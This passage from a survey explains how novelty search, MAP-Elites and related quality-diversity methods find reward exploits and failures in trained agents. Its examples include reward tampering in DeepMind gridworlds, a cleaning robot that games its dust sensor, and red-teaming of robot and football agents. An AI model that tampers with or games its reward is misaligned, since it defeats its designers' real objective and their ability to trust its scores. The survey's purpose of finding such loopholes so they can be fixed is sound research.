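A later paper, *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argues that a search without a target comes to behave, in the long run, like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. This is useful because there is no direct way to draw a random behaviour. A researcher can easily generate random programs, but many of them may behave alike. *BR-NS* (2021) describes the same tendency in a deceptive maze, where the archive approached an even spread over the whole space.

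*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) helps to explain how this happens. In three simulated environments, novelty search favoured parents whose mutated offspring showed many different behaviours. Together, the members of the population soon covered the reachable behaviours, although no single parent's offspring could.

If the sampling were perfectly uniform, the chance of finding an exploit would depend on how much of the behaviour space it occupied. 5,000 samples would miss an exploit that filled a thousandth of the reachable space less than 1 percent of the time, but would miss one that filled a millionth 99.5 percent of the time, however high its reward. The choice of descriptor affects these odds, because giving more weight to one measurement enlarges some regions relative to others. Novelty search is therefore poorly suited to finding exploits that need one very precise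 behaviour, unless it finds a partial version that scores high enough for a local search to improve.

### Deceptive rewards tested again in 2023

Deceptive mazes remain a common test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them. Feiden and Garcke (2023) made one of the broader comparisons in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*. They generated 100 mazes on a six-by-six grid and again rewarded the agent for ending close to the goal. Each method trained the same kind of small neural network, had the same number of simulated steps, and ran on every maze once with each of six random seeds.

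| Method | Final result solves the maze | Some candidate solves it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (reinforcement learning) | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Evolution strategy, selecting by score | 17.7% | 60% |
| Evolution strategy, selecting by novelty | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| Evolution strategy, selecting by both | 21.9% | 63.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 86.8–87.8% | Same |
| Voronoi-Elites | 89.5–94.2% | Same |

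Voronoi-Elites keeps an archive of 72 candidates and needs no grid. When a new candidate would exceed that limit, the algorithm compares the two most similar candidates and removes the one with the lower score. Every 20 generations, it uses the same rule to shrink the archive to 20 candidates, which Feiden and Garcke found improved exploration.

Selecting by novelty made little difference here, but this was a weak test of the original algorithm. The evolution strategies kept only five agents and updated one at a time, in a direction estimated by testing random changes to it. Lehman and Stanley's maze population had 250 members, which could spread out over many places at once.

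Much of the gap in the first column comes from solutions that the evolution strategies found and then lost. A team looking for exploits can avoid this loss by recording every candidate, so the second column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MAP-Elites leads the score-driven evolution strategy by about 27 percentage points, down from about 70 in the first. Feiden and Garcke did not test whether restarting the simpler method within the same budget would have narrowed the gap further.

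They also found that the standard measure of quality-diversity methods, which combines an archive's coverage with its candidates' scores, did not predict success. Changing the descriptor raised MAP-Elites from its lowest value on this measure to its highest, but MAP-Elites solved 86.8 percent of the mazes with either descriptor. Planting loopholes behind low-scoring behaviours would be a more direct test.

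## MAP-Elites and the archive of best solutions of each kind, from 2015

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) uses a fixed grid and keeps the best candidate found for each cell. This avoids a problem in novelty search with local competition, where a candidate's rivals change as the population moves. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced MAP-Elites as a way to prepare a robot for injury. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described the algorithm in detail.

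### How the algorithm works

Before the search starts, the user picks a reward function and a few descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Every combination of intervals is one cell. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Start with an empty archive.
2. Generate a set number of random candidates.
3. Run each candidate and record its reward and its descriptors.
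4. Look up the cell that matches the descriptors. If the cell is empty, or the candidate in it has a lower reward, store the new candidate there. Otherwise discard the new candidate.
5. Pick one stored candidate at random, with the same chance for every filled cell.
6. Copy it and mutate the copy, or combine it with a second stored candidate.
7. Take the result through steps 3 and 4, then go back to step 5. Stop after a fixed number of evaluations, or when the archive is full enough.

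The stored candidates are called elites. The reward matters only in step 4, where a candidate competes with the current elite of its own cell. An elite with 12 points therefore has as many children as one with 100, and copies of a winner can't take over because they all land in the same cell. On the TwoMax problem, with the number of ones as the descriptor, the all-ones and all-zeros strings would be in different cells, so neither could displace the other.

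A child often lands in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites and found that most had a parent nearby on the grid, but that a line of descent could cross large parts of it. A program that is mediocre in one cell can therefore have a very good descendant in another. They also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which a single MAP-Elites search produced better candidates in each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

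Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns, and compared it with novelty search with local competition, ordinary score-driven evolution and random sampling. The descriptors were a network's total connection cost and how far the network divided into separate modules. They ran each method 20 times, with the same number of evaluations. To keep the comparison fair, they recorded every candidate that the other methods evaluated and sorted the best ones into the same grid.

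MAP-Elites filled the most cells, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, probably because the task was deceptive. Random sampling came second in cells filled, ahead of both evolutionary methods. Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary, and they did not report a score-driven search that restarted within its budget, so MAP-Elites' advantage over repeated ordinary search is uncertain.

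### The cleaning robot on a grid

The designers of the cleaning robot might choose two descriptors: how far it drives in a day and how much dust is in its bin at the end. If they split each into two intervals, the grid has four cells. A thorough search would end with these elites:

| | Little dust in the bin | Much dust in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| **Short drive** | Shaking the sensor (90) | Dumping and re-collecting dust (100) |
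| **Long drive** | Pushing dust past the sensor (70) | Honest cleaning (50) |

The designers see three exploits at once instead of only the 100, together with the honest behaviour for comparison.

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a candidate, in this case 4 of 4. The QD-score (short for quality-diversity score) is the sum of the elites' rewards:

QD-score = 100 + 90 + 70 + 50 = 310

The sum works as a measure only if no reward is negative, because filling an empty cell with a negative reward would lower it. Neither measure separates exploits from legitimate solutions. To do that, the designers need exploit coverage, the share of cells that hold a confirmed exploit. Here it is 3 of 4.

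The fourth exploit, the full-bin swap (80), involves a short drive and leaves much dust in the bin, so it falls in the same cell as the dumping trick, which scores higher and takes the place in the archive. The search may have found the swap many times and discarded it each time. A log of all candidates would still contain it, but someone would have to find it among thousands of dumping programs with the same descriptors. Cully and colleagues note that keeping several candidates per cell could help, and that they kept only one to save computation.

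Suppose the designers add a third descriptor, whether the robot ever detaches its own bin. The grid now has eight cells. The swap gets its own cell, and so does the stepping stone to it, a zero-scoring robot that has released its bin but can't yet attach another. On the smaller grid, MAP-Elites discarded that robot because sensor-shaking scored higher in the same cell, so the new descriptor makes the exploit easier to reach as well as to see.

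If the other two new cells stay empty, coverage is 6 of 8 and the QD-score is 390. Exploit coverage is 4 of 8, a drop from 75 percent to 50 percent, even though the search has found one more exploit. These numbers are comparable only between searches that use the same grid, and even then researchers calculate coverage differently. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, while others divide by the total number of cells.

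One loophole can also fill several cells. A program that drives a few laps before it starts dumping dust might score 85, and it would displace honest cleaning from the original grid. Exploit coverage would then be 4 of 4, even though the search had found no new loophole.

### A six-legged robot with 13,000 gaits

Cully and colleagues wanted a walking robot to recover quickly from an injury such as a broken leg. Before the robot went into use, they used MAP-Elites to build an archive of gaits in simulation. An injured robot tried gaits from this archive, starting with the most promising, and used each trial to update its estimates of how well similar gaits would work. It typically took about a minute to find a gait that worked.

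Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. The reward was the distance the robot walked forward in five simulated seconds. Six descriptors, one per leg, recorded the share of time each foot touched the ground. Each descriptor took one of five values from 0 to 100 percent, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A run of 40 million evaluations took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and ended with roughly 13,000 gaits.

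In a comparison with 20 million evaluations per method, MAP-Elites filled 83 percent of the cells and random sampling filled 55 percent. Random sampling found many kinds of gait but few good ones. Its elites moved at 0.06 metres per second on average, compared with 0.22 for those from MAP-Elites.

One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it, as Lehman and colleagues recount. In the video, the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation did not count the first few tenths of a second, when the robot still stood on its feet. MAP-Elites kept the first program to walk this way because its cell was empty, whereas a search for speed alone would have kept the gait only if it had been the fastest of all.

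Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect programs that would make a robot arm move a small box from a table to as many different places as possible. In the normal set-up, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Under one program, the arm pushed the box towards its own base, drew the gripper back and swept it fast across the table. The blow forced the gripper's fingers open and they closed firmly on the box, so the arm could again carry it to many places.

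### Exploits or legitimate solutions?

Lehman and colleagues classify elbow walking as a valid solution and forced grasping as the exploitation of a bug. Both behaviours scored well under the rules the researchers had written, so the difference lies in what the researchers wanted.

Elbow walking was worth keeping in the archive because a robot with damaged feet might need it. The same gait would have been an exploit if the robot had to carry a tray. Forced grasping undermined an experiment about what an arm can do without a working gripper. If the gripper had broken by accident in a factory, the same movement might have counted as a clever repair, though it could also have damaged the fingers.

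A measurement error alone can turn a harmless behaviour into an exploit. The real six-legged robot used a depth camera on its back to estimate how far it had walked. When an injury made it flip over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. Cully and colleagues therefore replaced every reading below zero or above two metres with zero. Without this correction, a robot lying on its back might have registered as the fastest walker.

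Experimenters can also wrongly suspect that a valid solution exploits a bug. Babak Hodjat tested a system called EC-Star on a problem of forwarding the right input signal, and it evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the reward calculation, but when they checked a solution on every possible input, it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

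An archive holds a program, its descriptors and its reward for each filled cell. If an honest program and a cheating one have the same descriptors and reward, the recorded information about their behaviour can't distinguish them. Lehman and colleagues observe that reward functions often lack experts' unstated knowledge, and descriptors can leave out the same knowledge. Checking the elites in other ways takes longer as archives grow. One person would need 18 hours to watch each of the 13,000 gaits for its full five seconds.

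### Choosing the descriptors

Cully and colleagues also tested how much their choice of descriptors mattered. In simulation, they replaced foot contact with ten other sets of measurements, including the tilt of the body, the energy used by each leg and the force on each foot. They also drew six measurements at random from a list of 63. The injured robot recovered about equally well with most of these choices.

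Their experiment with an eight-jointed arm was less reassuring. The arm had to reach a bin after one of 14 kinds of damage. It always succeeded with 12 of them, but with the other two it reached the bin in only 60 and 80 percent of attempts. The archive didn't contain the movements that would have worked. Cully and colleagues mainly blame the descriptors, which were only the two coordinates of the gripper's final position.

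The two results are compatible. An injured walker can use any of many decent gaits, and most sensible descriptors will preserve some of them, but the arm sometimes needed one particular kind of movement. Finding a given exploit is more like the arm's problem, so it will probably be more sensitive to the choice of descriptor than walking was.

Adding more descriptors is the obvious precaution, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. Twelve descriptors with five values each would give the six-legged robot 5¹² cells, about 244 million. Filling them at the speed of the original experiment would take at least twelve weeks, even if every evaluation landed in a new cell. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) points out that the algorithm already needs many evaluations on small grids.

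### Fewer cells, or none

One solution is to fix the number of cells in advance. The algorithm spreads that many points evenly over the descriptor space, and each point's cell, called a Voronoi cell, holds the candidates closest to it. Memory no longer grows with the number of descriptors, but the cells become coarser as descriptors are added. If 10,000 cells formed a regular grid, they would divide each descriptor into 100 steps when there are two descriptors, fewer than five when there are six, and fewer than two when there are 16. Very different exploits can then share a cell and displace each other.

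Large cells also slow the search. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, explain that a mutation must change a candidate a lot to move it from one large cell to the next, and most mutations are small.

Gradient-based variants use better-aimed changes. A gradient shows how a small adjustment to each parameter of a candidate would change its reward or its descriptors. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, combine the reward *f* and the descriptors *m*₁ to *m*ₖ into one function,

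g(θ) = |*c*₀| *f*(θ) + *c*₁*m*₁(θ) + … + *c*ₖ*m*ₖ(θ)

where θ stands for the candidate's parameters. A step that increases *g* pushes towards a higher reward and, depending on the signs of the other weights, towards more or less of each descriptor. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the weights are random. The other, CMA-MEGA, learns which weights have recently improved the archive.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested CMA-MEGA on a simulated arm with 1,000 joints that had to reach every possible position. After 10,000 iterations, plain MAP-Elites had covered 8 percent of the cells and CMA-MEGA 74 percent. Part of this gain does not require gradients. Elites of different kinds tend to have similar parameters, so a version of MAP-Elites that shifts a copy of one elite along the line between it and another covered 36 percent. On a task that varied the hair and eye colour in generated portraits,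 CMA-MEGA at first covered only 9 percent, while plain MAP-Elites covered 23 percent. After Fontaine and Nikolaidis changed how CMA-MEGA took its steps, it covered 31 percent.

These methods are less general because they need a reward function and descriptors that respond smoothly to small changes. A neural network that assigns the reward can meet this condition, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program cannot, since most small changes don't change the result. Some variants for simulated agents avoid this requirement by using reinforcement learning to estimate a gradient of the reward, but they provide no gradient for the descriptors.

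Soft Quality-Diversity removes the cells altogether. Its algorithm, SQUAD, improves a fixed number of candidates together and tries to maximize

sum of all *f*ᵢ − sum over all pairs of √(*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ) × exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / γ²)

Here *f*ᵢ is the reward of candidate *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the descriptors of candidates *i* and *j*. The first part raises every reward. The second part penalizes pairs that behave alike, most heavily when both score high. The user sets γ, which controls how far apart two candidates must be before the penalty fades.

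If dumping dust (100) and swapping the bin (80) had identical descriptors, the penalty would be √8,000, or about 89. Together they would be worth 91, less than dumping alone, so the algorithm would favor changes that made their descriptors differ more. Once the descriptors differed by more than a third of γ, the pair would be worth more than either one alone. A grid would keep only the better of the two if they fell in the same cell, and would keep both without a penalty if a cell boundary separated them.

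On a test problem with four descriptors, the gradient-based grid methods did slightly better than SQUAD. With 16, SQUAD had the highest average on both measures that combined quality with diversity, although its lead in QD-score over one other method was not statistically significant. Like the other gradient methods, SQUAD needs smooth reward functions and descriptors. The user also has to choose γ and the number of candidates, and a larger γ gives more variety but lower rewards. The main limitation is that someone still has to supply the descriptors. If two exploits have the same descriptor values, SQUAD can't separate them without changing at least one into something else.

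### Descriptors that nobody wrote by hand

*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes that descriptors written by people can miss important relationships, and that those from a trained classifier can inherit the biases of its training data. An earlier alternative, AURORA, trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from candidates the search has already found, and uses the compressed version as the descriptor.

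Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, use a record of everything an agent does. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run each policy several times and record every state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Pass each pair of state and action through a large set of random cosine waves, then average the results, giving earlier moments more weight. This turns the policy into one long list of numbers.
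3. Find the few directions in which these lists vary most across the archive, counting high-scoring policies more heavily. The positions along those directions are the descriptors.
4. Search with these descriptors for a while, then recalculate them from the larger archive.

The second step rests on a proof that the distance between two of these lists approaches a standard measure of how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions, as the number of runs and waves grows. Shaking a sensor and dumping dust would therefore look different even if nobody had thought of measuring vibration. This works only if the recorded states contain the difference. If they left out whether the bin was attached, the bin swap might still look much like ordinary collecting.

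Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated walking and swimming tasks, with three runs each. They scored it by placing its policies in a grid defined by expert-designed descriptors. AutoQD's QD-score was between 1.2 and 3.4 times that of a search that used those descriptors from the start. This is good evidence that learned descriptors can widen a search, though the test counted good policies of different kinds and did not look for exploits.

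The weaknesses appeared in two of the tasks. With a two-legged walker, the learned descriptors put too much weight on the foot joints and missed gaits that lifted the whole leg. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, the search produced many policies that were new and varied but slow, because they slid forward through tiny joint movements.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also warn that a small number of learned descriptors can concentrate the search on simple, stable behaviours such as not falling over. If most of the cleaning robot's early high scorers shook their sensors, AutoQD's descriptors might separate twenty ways of shaking but capture little about what the robot does with the bin. In a highly random environment, the method also needs many runs of each policy to describe it accurately. Learned descriptors have no names, so a designer would have to watch the behaviour in a filled cell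 to learn what kind it is.

Descriptors written by a language model are easier to read. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to choose four moments in a simulation, such as the first contact between a gripper and an object, and to write code that extracts information from each. A person can check this code before the search begins, but the model still has to predict which differences will matter. For Ecarlat's disabled gripper, it might well have measured where the arm touched the box but not how wide the fingers were open, because the fingers were not supposed to move.

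## Deliberate searches for many faults in game and control agents, 2021–2026

A descriptor is easier to judge when the experimenters already know the loophole. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, ran four evolutionary algorithms in two small worlds where an agent can tamper with its own reward, either by changing the reward function or by feeding it false information. The aim of this University of Oslo master's thesis was defensive, to find out whether a varied population would keep some solutions that did not tamper while the rest learned to. Such a population would also contain a collection of exploits.

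### Two worlds with known loopholes

Both worlds come from a test suite by the AI company DeepMind. The agent moves one square at a time around a grid for 100 steps.

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns a point at every step if the diamond is in the goal area, and loses a point for each rock there. The intended solution is to push the diamond in and leave the rocks alone, which earns 93 points. But one square on the grid works as a switch that turns the penalty for rocks into a reward. An agent that steps on it and then pushes in the diamond and all three rocks can earn 300. (Another switch reverses the reward for the diamond.)

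In the tomato world, the agent should water dry plants by walking over them, and it earns points for every plant that looks watered. One square changes what the agent sees so that all the plants look watered. Standing there earns about 54 points. Actually watering the plants is harder because they dry out again at random, and reinforcement learning agents designed to do this score only about 15.

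Each world also calculates a safety score, which is what the agent would have earned without the tampering. This score is the true objective, and Nilsen hid it from the algorithms.

Nilsen compared NEAT, selecting by reward, with novelty search, novelty search with local competition and MAP-Elites. Each algorithm evolved small neural networks in ten runs of a million evaluations. The three diversity methods used two kinds of descriptor:

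- The task-specific descriptor recorded where the diamond and the rocks ended up. In the tomato world, it recorded how many plants the agent had watered and how many different squares it had visited.
- The generic descriptor listed all 100 moves, which requires no knowledge of the task. No grid could hold the 4¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so for MAP-Elites Nilsen counted how often the agent chose each of the four directions.

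| Method and descriptor | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato world |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | Lost the honest solution | No good honest solutions |
| Novelty search, task-specific | Found the honest solution, but some runs lost it | Some honest watering |
| Local competition, task-specific | Kept the best honest solution in all 10 runs | Some honest watering |
| MAP-Elites, task-specific | Kept the best honest solution in all 10 runs | Some honest watering |
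| Novelty search, generic | Lost the honest solution | Poor |
| Local competition, generic | Kept the honest solution in many runs | Every final candidate tampered |
| MAP-Elites, generic | Kept the honest solution in most runs | Poor |

NEAT's best candidates all converged on the same kind of cheating. NEAT protects unusual network structures, but this did not help because very different networks can behave identically.

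The task-specific descriptor worked well in Rocks and Diamonds because it happened to separate honest solutions from cheating ones. The honest solution ends with the diamond in the goal area and the rocks outside. Cheating gives no advantage in that cell, because flipping the rock switch earns nothing when no rocks are in the goal area.

Counting the exploits in the same archive would be misleading, because many of them rely on one loophole. Once an agent has flipped the switch, it can push in one, two or three rocks, with or without the diamond, and each result can fill different cells. Removing the switch would prevent all of these exploits.

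The generic descriptor had a similar problem in the tomato world. It treated each route to the bucket square as a different behaviour, so in all ten runs novelty search with local competition filled its population with hundreds of routes to that square.

The tomato exploit was also so easy to find that every algorithm that used the reward reached the maximum within its first 100 evaluations. Nilsen suspects that this slowed the search for good watering, because the population no longer needed the skills that might have led to it. An easy exploit could slow the search for a more complicated one in the same way.

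### Faults in agents that have finished training

Software testers have used the same algorithms to search for starting situations in which a trained agent fails, without changing the agent. These faults are not exploits of the reward function, because the agent scores badly. But the testers also want many different results from a limited number of trials, and they usually compare their methods with random testing on the same budget.

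In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested agents on three standard tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking over obstacles on two legs, and driving a taxi around a grid. They counted a fault whenever a starting situation led the agent to break a fixed rule. The lander must not crash or leave the screen, the walker's body must not touch the ground, and the taxi must not hit a wall or try something illegal, such as dropping off a passenger it isn't carrying.

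For MAP-Elites, each candidate was a starting situation, such as the initial force on the lander or the order of the walker's obstacles. Mazouni and colleagues searched for situations that gave the agent a low total reward, because a pass or fail result gives the search little guidance. The descriptors recorded what the agent then did, which for the lander were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Novelty search used the same descriptors and ignored the reward.

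The baselines were random testing and MDPFuzz, a specialised tool that mutates starting situations and keeps those that lead the agent through unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method ran ten times, with 5,000 tests per run. The table shows the number of faults each method found relative to random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
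| Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search gave results that varied a lot between runs on the lander, and it depended more than MAP-Elites on the choice of descriptors. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors on the walker, MAP-Elites always found at least 11.5 percent more faults than random testing, while novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer to 90 percent more.

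These figures count different starting situations, many of which may expose the same weakness. Mazouni and colleagues therefore also counted the cells that contained at least one fault. MAP-Elites and novelty search had a clear advantage only on the lander, where they found 189 percent and 138 percent more faulty cells than random testing. On the walker, despite the extra faults, the number of faulty cells was about the same as with random testing.

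Mazouni and colleagues then measured how far apart the agent's final states were when it failed, which did not depend on the descriptors. On the lander, the final states from the diversity methods were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. These failures count as many faults if they are grouped by first contact, but may be only one if they are grouped by the crash.

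*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) groups records of whole failed runs after the search is over and counts each group as one unique failure. It keeps this grouping separate from the measure of diversity that guides the search. This separation is also useful when searching for exploits, because a search will look good on the descriptors it was set to vary.

The number of failures a search finds can be much larger than the number of distinct ones. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict test outcomes and uses the predictions to choose tests. In a driving simulator called DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by the model found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of them exactly repeated known failures, and the other 3.8 fell into only 1.1 groups on average. Ranking the tests with the same model instead found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. The genetic algorithm also found more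 groups when the model was less accurate, apparently because the model's errors pushed it away from known failures.

### Random testing against MAP-Elites on better agents

An independent comparison was less favourable to MAP-Elites. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) applied the MAP-Elites version of Mazouni and colleagues' method to well-trained agents, which failed in at most 226 of 100,000 random tests. They compared it with their own method, Prior Random Testing, which spreads its tests evenly but starts with the situations that a person expects to be hardest. They measured how many tests each method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

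| Task | Random testing | MAP-Elites | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 567 | 70 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2,177 | 656 | 444 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 1,261 | 1,789 | 525 |

MAP-Elites was slower than random testing on three of the four tasks, though only slightly on the lander. The pole task shows why, since the agent earns 500 points whenever it keeps the pole up to the end. Every successful test therefore has the same score, which gives the search no information about where a failure might be. In the valley task, low-scoring successes surrounded the failures and led the search to them. An exploit search would have the same problem as in the pole task if its reward function only passed or failed each output.

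Lin and colleagues point out that most such methods are judged on the total number of failures they find, which is a different measure from how quickly they find the first one. MAP-Elites found many failures on the pole task, but after finding one, it concentrated on variations of that failure. It missed a group of failures in which the cart started at the far left with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues expected that more tests would not easily have fixed this.

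Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the result. Published settings were available only for the lander, so Lin and colleagues had to adapt settings for the other tasks. They also measured diversity by how widely the starting situations were spread, whereas MAP-Elites is designed to vary the agent's behaviour. Still, random testing takes little effort, and a team that has no informative score should probably try it first. If the team can guess where the loopholes are, starting there may reduce the effort further.

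### Mistakes a weaker player would not make

A failed test shows a fault in the agent only if a better agent could have passed it. A search for low scores that doesn't check this may fill its archive with tests that no agent could pass.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by comparing the agent with weaker ones. Its method, MADRID, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that had learned to play simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training. Each candidate was a starting position for the ball and 20 players. The search used a version of MAP-Elites that divided the pitch into 160 cells and sorted candidates by the position of the ball. It kept a separate grid for each of 51 reference agents (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game), making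 8,160 cells in all.

The score of a starting position was an estimate of TiZero's regret, meaning how much better it could have done:

regret = (result of the reference player against TiZero) − (result of TiZero against itself)

A result is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. If an old version of TiZero scores from some position, but the final version gets 0 from the same position against the same opponent, the regret is 1 and a better move evidently existed. Chance plays a large part in the game, so Samvelyan and colleagues averaged four attempts.

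In about 90 percent of the difficult positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. The weaker player scored about 70 percent of the time. Average regret on random positions was slightly below zero, since TiZero was usually the better player. Another baseline kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutating those already found. It did nearly as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind.

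These baselines show that building on earlier finds helps. Samvelyan and colleagues did not run a search that simply maximized regret and restarted whenever it got stuck, so the baselines don't isolate the grid's contribution.

The researchers identified the kinds of mistake by watching the highest-ranked positions. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. It shot from narrow angles when it could have moved somewhere better, and held on to the ball when a teammate had a better chance. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could get past three defenders by running slowly. The archive had thousands of cells, but the ball's position is a poor guide to which of these mistakes a cell contains, so people still had to group them.

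In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) exclude impossible situations in another way. They test models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, and they vary the lighting, the camera and the positions of objects. The robot tries each scene four times. The score is the share of failures, except that a scene with four failures scores zero. This favours scenes the robot can sometimes manage. Zhao and colleagues need such scenes because they retrain the model on its own successes. The retrained models coped better with unfamiliar difficult scenes than models retrained using random search or a search for failures alone. However, the scoring rule would be a drawback for compiling a full list of weaknesses, because it also discourages scenes that are possible but in which the robot always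 fails.

This search takes its descriptors from the activity inside the robot's own model at the start of each attempt, reduced to two numbers, so nobody has to write them. Scenes count as different if they produce different activity in the model. As with other learned descriptors, a person would still have to look at the scenes to see what went wrong.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MADRID together with Rainbow Teaming, which searches for varied prompts that make language models misbehave.

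### Withholding the reward for known strategies

In a game, one player's weakness gives another player a way to score. If the weak player is part of the game, such as a computer-controlled goalkeeper, a trick that beats it every time is an exploit, because the attacker earns the reward for goals without the skill the designers wanted scoring to take.

Game companies have searched for such problems automatically for some years. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the Wuji system combined evolution with reinforcement learning in 2019 and found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. Researchers at Electronic Arts later rewarded agents for novelty to get them to reach more of a game's possible states. In 2023, Ariyurek and colleagues published Alternative Path Finder, which changes the reward to steer a testing agent away from paths that earlier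 tests covered.

Fuchs and colleagues, also at Electronic Arts, used a related idea to test the goalkeeper in a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally spend hours looking for ways to beat this goalkeeper, and have to start again whenever the developers change it. The new method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains one attacker after another and stops paying for strategies that earlier attackers have found:

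1. Train an attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and for taking promising shots. Stop when it scores on 90 percent of its attempts, or when it has not improved for 50,000 steps.
2. Let it score 100 goals. Record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot, such as a backhand. These two facts define its strategy.
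3. Add the strategy to a list, unless the attacker scores on less than 10 percent of its attempts.
4. Train a new attacker from scratch. It earns nothing for a goal if a strategy on the list uses the same type of shot from within 2 metres.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The attacker has the same controls as a human player, and Fuchs and colleagues limited its reaction speed, so that a person could copy whatever it found.

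RAID follows the usual cycle of finding an exploit and patching it, but it patches the reward instead of the game. Developers don't have to repair the goalkeeper between rounds, and all the strategies come from the same version of the game. If RAID were applied to the cleaning robot, after the first run it would stop rewarding the robot for dumping dust, and after the second it would stop rewarding it for shaking a sensor. It could list all four exploits before anyone had to design a fix.

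Fuchs and colleagues chose this approach over methods that train several different agents at once, because in those methods the measure of difference changes as the agents learn, which can make training unstable. They also wanted testers with no knowledge of reinforcement learning to be able to adjust the method, and a distance of 2 metres is easy to understand.

### Ten strategies instead of two

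The baseline was 20 attackers trained with the ordinary reward and different random seeds. Nine learned a snap shot from the left side of the goal and eleven learned a backhand from the right. RAID found both strategies and eight more.

The comparison of the 20 ordinary training runs with two RAID experiments of ten runs each is reasonably fair. An ordinary run took between 16 and 152 minutes. A RAID run in the ten-run experiment took 84 minutes on average, or 14 hours in total, on one computer with a single graphics card.

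None of the 20 baseline runs found any of the eight other strategies, so an ordinary run probably had less than a 14 percent chance of ending on one of them. At 14 percent, 20 runs would have missed all eight only about 5 percent of the time. More seeds might eventually have found some of them, but RAID found them much sooner.

When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. These exploits were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. The matches are good evidence that RAID's results included real exploits, as judged by people who had no part in the search. They are weaker evidence that RAID can find exploits that testers miss, since Fuchs and colleagues report none that were new to the team. The researchers don't say which six strategies matched, so that players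 can't use them.

In a longer experiment, Fuchs and colleagues stopped after 30 training runs over 48 hours. Each of the first ten runs produced a strategy that scored often enough to go on the list. Only nine of the next 20 did, including three of the last 11. This falling yield suggests that most of the easily learned strategies were already on the list, but the yield also depends on how they defined a strategy. If they had distinguished strategies only by the position of the shot, they would have expected to run out of new ones sooner.

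In this game, a simple way of forcing variety worked better than repetition. RAID was not compared with MAP-Elites or any other quality-diversity method, so the result does not show which way of forcing variety is best.

### Loopholes in the exclusion rule

The rule that withholds the reward is part of a reward function, and it had loopholes too. One attacker learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. RAID recorded only the average position. About a third of the shots came from more than 2 metres away from that average, so later attackers could still earn the full reward for repeating them.

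In an extreme case, an attacker might divide its shots equally between two places more than 4 metres apart. The average would lie halfway between them, more than 2 metres from every shot. RAID would then list a strategy the attacker never used, and the next attacker could learn the same behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them.

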